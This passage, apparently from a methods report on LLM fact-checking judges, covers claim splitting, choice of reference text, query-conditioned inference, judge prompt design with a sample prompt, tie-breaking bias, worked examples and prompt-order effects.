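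Added context can also be wrong. Claimify puts whatever it infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can tell the inferred words from the original ones. If a sentence has two plausible readings, Claimify checks whether readers would probably agree on one of them, given the question and the surrounding text. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle it, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

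Metropolitansky and Larson tried three models as the basis for Claimify, and these dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason. The dropped sentences never reach the judge, so they don't appear in the inconclusive count. Anyone reporting a support rate should also report how many sentences the system dropped, since otherwise a vague answer could look better than a precise one.

Undated claims are particularly difficult. Whether "The unemployment rate decreased in California" is true depends on the period, but the sentence contains no ambiguous phrase for Claimify to detect. Metropolitansky and Larson decided not to reject every undated claim, because many texts give no dates.

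### Removing statements that cannot be checked

Much of what chatbots write is advice, speculation or general comment. Annotators in the Claimify study labelled 6,490 sentences and found a factual claim in 63% of them. If the judge received the rest, it would probably label most of them inconclusive, and the chatbot would seem to make many unsupported claims.

Claimify therefore looks for checkable content before it splits a sentence into claims. It discards predictions such as "This could revolutionize transplantation". If only part of a sentence is checkable, it rewrites the sentence to keep that part. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a statement about how fast an explosion can spin a neutron star but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed this step, the macro F1 for keeping checkable details and leaving out the others fell from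 83.7% to 54.4%, a larger drop than when they removed the step that resolves ambiguity.

The filter should remove claims that nobody could check, such as "The trial is an inspiration to doctors everywhere." It should keep a claim like "The trial was run in Germany" even if the current reference doesn't settle it, because another source could.

### When splitting improves the verdicts

Splitting a claim into separate facts does not reliably make a judge more accurate. In *MiniCheck*, splitting claims into two to four facts each hardly changed GPT-4's results but raised the cost by a factor of two to four. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

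Splitting a claim into parts seems to help mainly when each part has its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. The gain almost disappeared when each part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead. On another dataset, where the parts had no evidence of their own, splitting lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points.

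The parts must also be relevant. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of claims about numbers, found that splitting claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse. Some of the questions were about side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the number it was supposed to check.

Chung and colleagues compared atomic claims with whole sentences. On summaries written by a language model, clinicians agreed with each other more often about atomic claims (88.5%) than about sentences (84.7%), presumably because a sentence with several claims may have no single correct label. But the judge matched the clinicians' consensus more often on sentences (92.7%) than on atomic claims (88.8%).

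That comparison changed the reference as well as the claim. When the claims were sentences, the system also stored the patient's records as sentences, which held roughly twice as much information as the same number of atomic facts. The judge may have done better on sentences because it was given more of the record.

### What the judge needs to see

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho tested how much the reference text affects the judge's verdicts. They kept the judge and the prompt the same and changed only the material the judge saw.

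Their clearest result comes from 1,100 claims in LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Three judges checked every claim with and without the document. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

A better judge did not make up for a missing document. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.587 without the document, well below the lowest score of any judge that was given it. This is expected, because a judge without the document has only its outside knowledge.

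In an example of this problem from another dataset, RAGTruth, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the chatbot answered that the retrieved passages didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a cost of $100–$300 per square foot.

However, the judge may not need the whole source. For 166 answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. They measured recall (here, the share of human-marked errors that the judge found) and counted false alarms in answers without errors.

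| Material shown to the judge | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Closest 11% | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| Full source with numbered sentences, citation required | 0.922 | 2.88 |

The short version kept 98% of the recall but raised more false alarms, so it missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. Selecting sentences did not help with long documents either. On a summarisation dataset where the full source had barely improved the judge's verdicts, showing only the most relevant passages changed balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680.

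Adding irrelevant documents did limited harm as long as the correct source was also included. In a larger RAGTruth test, recall fell from 0.923 to 0.903 with two irrelevant documents, 0.887 with five and 0.873 with ten. Replacing the source with one from a different question was much worse. The judge then raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the correct one, so a search that returns the wrong document can be worse than one that returns nothing.

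A text can also be correct but unsuitable as a reference. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries against either the original article or a good human-written summary.

| Reference | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Human summary | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and human summary | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Adding the human summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, because the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge compared the two summaries and neglected the article. For example, a second summary of the invented trial might mention enrolment and relapse but not deaths. A judge that relied on it would find no support for "nobody died", although this is in the original text.

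This result held in three runs, but with only one judge and one dataset. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped, raising balanced accuracy by about 0.05 when the judge already had the relevant passage. The harm therefore seems to come from assuming that one acceptable text contains everything another could correctly say.

The RAGTruth and news results are less reliable than the LLM-AggreFact results. The judges wrote their complaints in free text, and a small language model decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. In one RAGTruth comparison, showing the source raised recall from 65% to 91% under this method. Under a stricter method based on quoted words, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. LLM-AggreFact scoring doesn't need this matching because the judge's verdicts are compared directly with human labels.

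Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, and most of the quantitative predictions failed. They wrote down 83 testable statements before the experiments and tested 81, of which 32 met the target and 50 went in the predicted direction. The measured effects of showing or hiding a source don't depend on the theory, but the failed predictions are a reason not to use the theory to predict results for other tasks.

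### Using the question to decide what to check

Sometimes the text to be checked says several things and only one of them matters. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a question along with the two texts. The judge decides only whether the reference supports what the other text says about that question. "Jack is working in the park" normally contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park". If the question is "Where is Jack?", the first supports the second, because both place him in the park.

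The question picks out the claim to judge, so there is less need to split the text by rewriting it. "The trial enrolled 412 adults, and two of them died" can be true as an answer to "How many adults enrolled?" and false as an answer to "Did anyone die?" A question can also turn a fragment into a claim, as when "Nine" answers "How many hospitals took part?"

Canby and colleagues adapted four datasets to this format and tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families. These are the average balanced accuracies with a few worked examples in the prompt.

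| Dataset | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Opposing answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot answers from retrieved passages | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Some of the gap follows from how the researchers built the data. The biographies have an average of 28 questions for each pair of texts, and a judge that isn't given the question can't vary its verdict between them. Even the best single verdict for each pair would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.75. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers relabelled small samples by hand, they agreed with 76% to 94% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

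Answering the question from each text separately and comparing the two answers scored 0.74 on the biographies and 0.59 on the chatbot answers, worse on average than judging the full texts with worked examples. The short answers can lose the link between the texts. If one answer to "Who won the track meet?" is "Charlotte" and the other is "the only girl in the class", the answers alone don't show that they refer to the same person.

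A judge still needs the source text when it is given the question. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge an answer without its source, adding the question raised the share of correct answers it flagged from 20% to 54%. They suspect that the judge generated its own answer and marked any other answer as wrong.

### When the relevant passage is missing

If a search misses the right passage, the judge can be correct about the reference it received and still give a misleading verdict. For example, the search might find the first two sentences about the trial but not "Nobody died."

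| Claim | Verdict with the full reference | Verdict with the last sentence missing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 adults took part | True | True |
| Nobody died | True | Inconclusive |
| Two patients died | False | Inconclusive |

If a report counted inconclusive verdicts as errors, it would record a failed search as a mistake by the writer of "nobody died". But it would omit the error in "two patients died" if it counted only false verdicts.

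Kumar and colleagues tested something close to this by removing the sentences nearest each claim, including the part that supported it, and giving the judge the other 89% of the source. False alarms nearly tripled.

In the hospital study, the number of retrieved facts affected agreement with clinicians more than any other setting Chung and colleagues varied. They tried between 5 and 50 facts per claim. As the number rose, some verdicts changed, most of them to the label the clinicians had chosen. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts. Sorting the facts by date or relevance made little difference.

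These results are compatible with the finding that 11% of a source can be nearly enough, because the RAGTruth sources were a few passages already chosen for the question, whereas the evidence about a patient may be spread over many notes from several hospital stays. The right amount of text depends on how reliably the search ranks the decisive passage near the top.

Running the inconclusive claims again with more passages can reveal retrieval errors. If a verdict changes to true because a new passage supports the claim, the first search missed that passage. If the verdict stays inconclusive, the evidence may be missing from the whole collection. Chung and colleagues expect this when a patient is new to a hospital that hasn't imported their earlier records. The system would label much of the patient's summary "not addressed", their term for claims that the records don't mention, even though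 the patient and the doctor both know the summary is correct.

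## Writing the prompt

The prompt has to explain the whole labelling scheme, because a model given only the words *true*, *false* and *inconclusive* will supply its own meanings for them. The prompt below uses the scheme from the earlier sections. Its parts come from published prompts or address errors that researchers have found, but nobody has tested the parts together.

```
Decide whether the REFERENCE supports the CLAIM.

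EVIDENCE
- The REFERENCE is your only evidence. Ignore whatever else you know
  about the subject, even if you are sure of it.
- You may use everyday knowledge, such as that Paris is in France.
- Use the QUESTION only to work out what the CLAIM refers to.

LABELS
- true: the REFERENCE states or clearly implies every part of the CLAIM.
- false: the REFERENCE states or clearly implies something incompatible
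  with at least one part of the CLAIM.
- inconclusive: the CLAIM fits neither definition.

HARD CASES
1. If the REFERENCE does not mention a part of the CLAIM, that part is
   inconclusive.
2. Rule 1 does not apply if the CLAIM is about what the REFERENCE contains.
   An omission then counts as evidence. For example, "The report gives no
   figure" is true if the report gives none.
3. If passages disagree about a part of the CLAIM, that part is
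   inconclusive.
4. One false part makes the whole CLAIM false. If no part is false, one
   inconclusive part makes the whole CLAIM inconclusive.
5. If you still cannot choose between two labels, answer inconclusive.

EXAMPLES
Reference: "The trial enrolled 412 adults at nine hospitals. Relapse fell
in the treated group. Nobody died."
- "More than 400 adults took part." 412 is more than 400. Verdict: true
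- "Two patients died." The reference says that nobody died. Verdict: false
- "The trial was run in Germany." The reference names no country.
  Verdict: inconclusive
- "Treatment cut relapse by a third." The reference gives the fall but not
  its size. Verdict: inconclusive
- "The trial enrolled 412 adults, and two of them died." The first part is
  right, but nobody died. Verdict: false

QUESTION: {question, or "none"}
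REFERENCE: {reference}
CLAIM: {claim}

Fill in these JSON fields in this order:
- "reasoning": each part of the CLAIM and what the REFERENCE says about it
- "passages": the words of the REFERENCE that decide the verdict, copied
  exactly, or "NONE"
- "verdict": "true", "false" or "inconclusive"
- "runner_up": the other label if rule 5 applied, or "none"
```

A program replaces the words in curly brackets for each claim.

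### Evidence, labels and hard cases

The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* follows a similar evidence rule. Its prompt makes the quote the only source of support and describes the question as "CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE". The judge needs the question because clinical answers often don't describe the patient. Suppose a nurse asks about a 58-year-old man with diabetes, and the answer is that he should take a statin. A guideline sentence recommending statins for adults with diabetes supports that claim, but the judge needs the question to connect the two, because the answer doesn't mention his diabetes.

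What counts as everyday knowledge depends on the reader. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a football report in which a model took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same team. A reader who doesn't follow English football might not know that they are. Anyone building a judge for a specialist field should therefore replace the Paris example with one from that field.

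Small differences in the label definitions can change how strict the judge is. Seo and colleagues used two prompts. One, taken from SAFE, tells the judge to accept a claim if the reference strongly implies it. The other tells the judge to reject a claim that contains any information missing from the reference. "The treatment prevented some relapses" would probably pass under the first prompt, because relapse fell in the treated group. It could fail under the second, because the reference doesn't state that the treatment caused the fall.

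The stricter prompt also has one rule for missing information and another for contradictions, but doesn't specify which takes precedence. Both rules apply to the claim "The trial was run in Germany, and two patients died" if the text omits one part and contradicts the other. This didn't affect the scores in that study, because Seo and colleagues merged the two negative labels when they scored the models. The order would matter with three labels, so the prompt above includes rule 4.

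Rule 1 deals with a mistake that judges still make. 政野, 清丸 and colleagues (2026), in *LLMの生成テキストの真偽検証のための日本語真偽判定データセットの構築*, built a dataset of Japanese claims and texts and tested GPT-4o on it. One claim was that Dostoevsky wrote *Fathers and Sons*, and the text listed some of his works. The model treated the claim as contradicted because the title wasn't on the list. (Turgenev wrote the novel, so the claim is false, but a partial list of Dostoevsky's works doesn't show that.)

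Rule 3 covers references that contain conflicting evidence. Xu's definitions include the same idea, requiring evidence to *consistently* support or refute a claim before the judge may choose either label. With only three labels, the prompt has to tell the judge to record the conflict separately from the verdict.

Published prompts differ a good deal in which of these parts they include.

| Prompt | Bars outside knowledge | Defines the labels | Tie rule | Worked examples | Written first |
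|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Yes | Yes | Less credit | None | Reasoning |
| Seo and colleagues, from SAFE | No | Only the positive one | None | None | Reasoning |
| Seo and colleagues, stricter version | Yes | Yes | None | Nine | Reasoning |
| Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* | No | No | None | None | Verdict |

### How a tie rule shifts the totals

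The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* has the judge settle ties by giving the claim less credit, but only for "a true toss-up, not as a general bias". Always resolving ties in the same direction still biases the totals, even if the judge does so only for real ties.

Suppose a judge confidently and correctly labels 80 of 100 claims, 50 as *true*, 20 as *false* and 10 as *inconclusive*. It rates *true* and *inconclusive* as equally likely for 12 others, and *false* and *inconclusive* as equally likely for the last 8. People would split each group of ties evenly between its two labels. The table shows what the judge would report under three rules.

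| | True | False | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| Ties go to *inconclusive* | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Ties go to the label with less credit | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Ties go to the label with more credit | 62 | 20 | 18 |

All three rules give 90% accuracy, since each gets half of the ties right. But the estimated share of true claims is 50% under two of them and 62% under the third, so a validation study that reports only accuracy would not reveal the bias.

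The rule for breaking ties between *true* and *inconclusive* can bias the reported rate of true claims. Let u be the share of all claims that end in such a tie, and q the share of those ties that people would label *true*. Labeling all the ties *inconclusive* lowers the reported rate by u × q, and labeling them all *true* raises it by u × (1 − q). Here u is 0.12 and q is 0.5, so the rate falls or rises by 6 percentage points.

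The bias probably varies between models, which would distort comparisons, because some models probably produce more ties than others. If q is 0.5 and ties make up 5% of one model's claims and 20% of another's, the rule lowers the first model's score by 2.5 points and the second's by 10. Long sentences seem likely to cause more ties, and in *Verifiable by Construction* Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote many more sentences of over 35 words than GPT-5.4. They also had lower support rates than GPT-5.4 among sentences of similar length, so neither length nor ties caused by length can explain the whole gap.

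"Less credit" is also hard to apply when the labels are *true*, *false* and *inconclusive*. If the judge hesitates between *inconclusive* and *false*, the label that gives less credit is *false*, so the rule would count a text that may not address the claim as contradicting it. The prompt above instead tells the judge to choose *inconclusive* whenever it can't decide between two labels. It also asks for the second choice, so that researchers can count these ties and recalculate the totals using the other label. A model's report of its own hesitation is only a rough guide, but without it researchers can't estimate how much the rule changes the results.

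### Worked examples

Seo and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose models with and without nine worked examples in the prompt, three for each of the labels *attributable*, *not attributable* and *contradictory*. The examples included reasoning that models had drafted and the researchers had checked and refined. The test set had 1,590 claims from 14 datasets, after the researchers had corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims.

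The prompt with examples raised macro F1 for all but one of the 12 models. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, rising from 85.4 to 88.7. Seo and colleagues also tested four of the models with four other sets of examples built in the same way.

| Model | No examples | Nine examples | Range over four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4–87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3–85.9 |
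| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5–84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4–75.1 |

The choice of examples made little difference as long as the prompt had some. But the examples can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the prompt that contained them also had stricter rules. The stricter rules lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate on 159 claims that the researchers had set aside as ambiguous, from about 85% with the SAFE prompt to 62%.

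Strictness may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, since making an already strict model stricter can worsen its judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strictest of the models when the prompt had no examples, accepting 56% of the ambiguous claims. With the second prompt it accepted 39%, and its macro F1 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets fell from 88.1 to 86.2.

The study scored *contradictory* and *not attributable* as one label, so it doesn't show whether examples help a judge tell *false* from *inconclusive*. 政野 and colleagues scored them separately and found that plain examples made the judgements worse. They used six labels: full, inferred and partial support, full and inferred contradiction, and unknown. GPT-4o labelled about 5,700 pairs of claim and text under four prompts, and the researchers averaged three runs of each. The table gives the F1 for each label.

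| Label | No examples | Six examples | Twelve examples | Six with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Inferred support | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Partial support | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Full contradiction | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inferred contradiction | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Unknown | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

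The examples without reasoning consisted of a claim, a text and the right label. With them in the prompt, the model more often mistook silence for contradiction. Doubling their number didn't help. Adding written reasoning to the same six examples, along with instructions on how to reason, raised macro F1 above the prompt without examples. (The scores for contradiction are shaky, because only about 120 of the pairs were contradictions.)

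The two studies agree on GPT-4o, which improved in both when the examples included reasoning, so each example in the prompt above gives a short reason before its verdict. The prompt has two inconclusive examples, because the reference can leave out all of a claim or only part of it, and one half-right claim to demonstrate rule 4.

### Reasoning and quotation before the verdict

A language model writes its output one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before. The reasoning therefore has to come before the verdict to influence it rather than just justify it. *Verifiable by Construction* fixes the order of the fields so that the judge writes its reasoning first, then copies the supporting words, and then gives a verdict.

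政野 and colleagues set out the reasoning in steps. GPT-4o first had to identify what the claim asserts and look for related content in the text. If it found none, it had to stop and answer *unknown*. Otherwise, it decided how the content bears on the claim. With these steps and the reasoned examples, GPT-4o labelled fewer unknown claims as full contradictions than with the plain examples, although the Dostoevsky error occurred with this set-up.

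Small models need training in how to reason before reasoning improves their verdicts. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (*ThinknCheck*, 2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict. It reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the 77.4% of a MiniCheck model seven times its size. Without the reasoning step, it reached 57.5%. When Rao and colleagues told the base model, which lacked this training, to think step by step, it did worse than when it answered directly.

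Some trained checkers don't need to reason before answering. MiniCheck answers directly and scores almost as well as ThinknCheck, which reasons first. Seo and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to answer in both ways, and it scored 83.8 with or without reasoning. They still see a use for written reasoning, because people can read it to find mistakes.

Among larger models, training in reasoning seems to bring a modest gain. Seo and colleagues compared two open models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. With the same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 78.1 and its reasoning version 81.7, while Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.2 and its reasoning version 82.9. None of these studies compares verdicts given with and without reasoning in a leading model from 2026, so the benefit for current judges could be smaller than these gains, particularly if the model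 already reasons before it writes anything.

The copied passages make the verdict easier to check. A program can search the reference for the judge's quotation and flag the verdict if the words aren't there. It can also flag any *false* verdict with "NONE" in the passages field, since the judge probably treated a lack of evidence as a contradiction. The field also helps distinguish two cases that share the inconclusive label, since "NONE" suggests that the reference doesn't address the claim, and two opposing passages suggest that it contains conflicting evidence.

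Most current models can copy text accurately enough for this. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the models that wrote the answers also had to quote the guidelines word for word. Eleven of the 14 models quoted accurately at least 94% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 got all 1,065 of its quotations right. The other three, all lightweight models, were accurate 66% to 79% of the time. Quotations counted as accurate even if they differed from the guidelines in capital letters or minor symbols, and a program that checks a judge's quotations should allow for these differences too.

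An accurate quotation doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. In the Dostoevsky case, the judge could have copied the list of works perfectly and still drawn the wrong conclusion. But requiring citations seems to reduce false alarms, and in the tests by Kumar and colleagues it did so with hardly any change in recall.

### Listing claims or judging the whole answer

Researchers who don't want a separate splitting step can give the judge a whole answer and have it list the claims itself, within the same call. Zhang tested whether this helps. The judges received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate *supported*, *partially supported* or *unsupported*. Each call used one of four designs:

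- **Answer's claims:** list the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
- **Rubric:** assess the candidate as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- **Reference's claims:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Both lists:** do both of the listing tasks.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two candidates, making 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference, labelled *supported*. In TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the other candidate was a wrong answer, labelled *unsupported*. In ASQA, whose questions have several possible readings, and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, the other candidate contained only half of the benchmark's answers and was labelled *partially supported*.

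Three judges ran all four designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran two. These are the percentages of rows on which they matched Zhang's labels.

| Dataset | Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer's claims | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 |
| | Rubric | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| | Reference's claims | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – |
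| | Both lists | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | – |
| ASQA | Answer's claims | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| | Rubric | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| | Reference's claims | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – |
| | Both lists | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | – |
| QAMPARI | Answer's claims | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| | Rubric | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| | Reference's claims | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – |
| | Both lists | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – |

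When GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite listed the answer's claims on ASQA, they scored little better than 50%, the score a judge would get by calling everything supported. They recognised 16% and 12.5% of the half answers as partial. When they listed the reference's claims instead, they recognised 87% and 74.5%.

The reason is that a list of the answer's claims can't show what the answer leaves out. Take the candidate answer "The trial enrolled 412 adults at nine hospitals." Both of its claims are in the reference, so a judge that checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. A judge that lists the reference's claims also looks for the fall in relapse and the absence of deaths, finds neither in the candidate and calls it partial. On ASQA, judges that made both lists did worse than judges that listed only the reference's claims.

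Wrong answers differ because the error is in the answer itself. On TruthfulQA, listing the answer's claims was at least as accurate as the rubric for every judge, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right. Claude Opus 4.6 called the candidate answer *unsupported* when it listed the answer's claims and *partially supported* when it used the rubric. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claims one at a time helps a judge notice contradictions.

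The designs also differ in how many tokens they use. On ASQA, listing the reference's claims took 28–29% more tokens than the rubric, and making both lists took 71–74% more. Listing the answer's claims also took more tokens there than the rubric did, and it matched the labels less well.

All of this depends on treating an omission as a fault. An entailment judge shouldn't treat it as one, because a reference can support a claim and also contain other information. Another ASQA question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. The half answer gave 28 July 1923, which matches the reference, but left out that work on the arch started in 1928. Zhang labels this answer *partially supported*. Under the definitions in this report the claim is true, so the judge that listed the answer's claims was right to accept it.

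Zhang's own check supports this. Zhang relabelled 60 rows, 20 from each dataset, by asking whether the candidate was factually correct. Nine labels changed, all for ASQA half answers and all from *partially supported* to *supported*. In one, the candidate gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the reference also covered its passage by Congress. Each cell below shows how many of the 60 verdicts matched the original labels, then how many matched the new ones.

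| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's claims | 53, then 54 | 49, then 54 | 48, then 55 |
| Rubric | 55, then 52 | 50, then 53 | 50, then 53 |
| Reference's claims | 59, then 50 | 56, then 51 | 55, then 52 |

Under the new labels, the ranking reverses for every judge. Listing the reference's claims goes from best to worst, because the judge gets no credit for noticing omissions that no longer count. Listing the answer's claims beats the rubric by only one or two rows, and one person did the relabelling and may have seen the judges' verdicts. The table is weak evidence that one design is better, but it shows that the ranking depends on what the labels mean.

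Strict completeness can also be an unreasonable standard for ordinary answers. Zhang had two Claude models answer 50 ASQA questions freely. Judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the answers. No person checked the answers against the references, so some may have been incomplete.

All four designs ask for the verdict in the first field and the lists of claims afterwards, which limits what the comparison can show about listing claims. A model that fills in the fields in order has chosen its label before it writes the list, so the list can't help it decide. This would also explain why a limit of 128 output tokens did no harm on ASQA, although the median response from Claude Opus 4.6 with a list of the answer's claims was about 250 tokens long. Zhang may therefore have measured mainly the effect of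 what the instructions told the judge to look for. Whether a list written before the verdict would do better remains untested.

A prompt for checking support should tell the judge to start from the answer's claims, and shouldn't mention completeness. Researchers who also want to know what an answer leaves out can ask that in a separate call that starts from the reference, and report that result separately.

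### Wording, field names and order

Zhang also rewrote two of the designs twice each, changing the phrasing and the order of the steps but not the task. On 50 ASQA rows, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with all three versions of the prompt that lists the answer's claims, even though one version included an instruction to consider completeness. The three rubric versions scored 88%, 94% and 94%. On 40 TruthfulQA rows, all six prompts scored between 95% and 97.5%. Changing what the judge had to check affected the scores more than rewriting the prompt did, although a six-point difference is still enough to reverse a close comparison between two models.

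The names of the output fields can matter too. Zhang gave judges the rubric but replaced the field for "unsupported or missing points" with the fields for lists of claims. On the same 50 rows, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%. These drops are only four and five rows, but a plausible explanation is that a judge is more likely to look for omissions when it has to fill in a field for them. In an entailment prompt, a field called "errors found" might likewise lead the judge to find errors.

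Other evidence on wording comes from tasks where the judge compares or grades answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test of two prompts with the same meaning on 10 questions, with 20 trials per question for each of two judges. The majority verdict changed between prompts on several questions, but the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports a larger test of whether rewording the request changes the verdict, but its tasks cover factual accuracy, coherence, relevance and preference, not whether a reference supports a claim.

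The order of the inputs had a large effect on small models. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, which was nearly the same as their score with no passage.

Ok and Lee attribute this to how these models process text. A model represents each word using only that word and the ones before it. If the options come first, their representations contain nothing from the passage and can't be revised later, so the model has to compare the options with the evidence in the single step in which it picks an answer. Models that process text in both directions, such as BERT, showed almost no gap.

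Two remedies partly worked. Repeating the options after the passage raised the score from 54.5% to 62.8%. Letting the models reason in writing cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 points to 7.5, because the reasoning comes after both the passage and the options. A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict should therefore be less affected by a bad order. Still, a good order takes no extra work, so the prompt above puts the reference before the claim and repeats the label names at the end. The gap was also larger for longer passages (over 20 points, compared with 6 or 7 for short ones), and references are often long.

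The closest evidence for larger models comes from a paraphrase task. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether two sentences mean the same thing, then swapped the sentences. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72 and the smaller model's stayed at 0.67. When the models had to choose the better of two answers, which are longer than the sentences, the swap lowered their scores by 0.03 and 0.05. Swapping the texts in an entailment task would change the question, because a text can support a claim without the claim supporting the text. The prompt must therefore clearly mark which text is the claim.

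Even the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can affect a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied this character and measured scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores was 18 to 29 points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap reflects a few bad separators more than constant instability. Its average score was 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, but it fell to 33% with a question mark.

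Nobody has repeated the separator test with entailment prompts or models from 2026. Two easy precautions are to put each example on a new line, which was among the best separators in that study, and to name the separator in the prompt. Naming the separator raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B by 14 points by itself.

The program that reads the verdicts also needs to handle some variation in format. Zhang's three main judges produced 14,400 responses across the four designs, and only 74% contained just a JSON object. Almost all the rest had a JSON object inside other text, and for nine the program had to search for the verdict by its pattern. The program recovered a valid label from every response. A stricter one would have discarded about a quarter of the verdicts or, worse, might have counted them as inconclusive.

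## Repeated calls, several roles and larger models

A judge can give different verdicts on the same claim, reference and prompt. Researchers have tried several ways to make the verdict more dependable. Some combine the same judge's answers to repeated calls, or its answers about the claim and the claim's negation. Others combine answers from different models, divide the work between roles or switch to a larger model. A cheaper approach is to keep a single verdict and estimate how likely it is to be right.

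### How often verdicts change

At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable next word, but on a commercial service its answers still vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at this setting to compare chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that depend on which other requests a server is handling, but did not test this.

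Gemini's verdicts changed on about one comparison in eight, and on those they flipped about 40% of the time. The totals varied much less than the individual verdicts. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top of the ranking in all ten runs.

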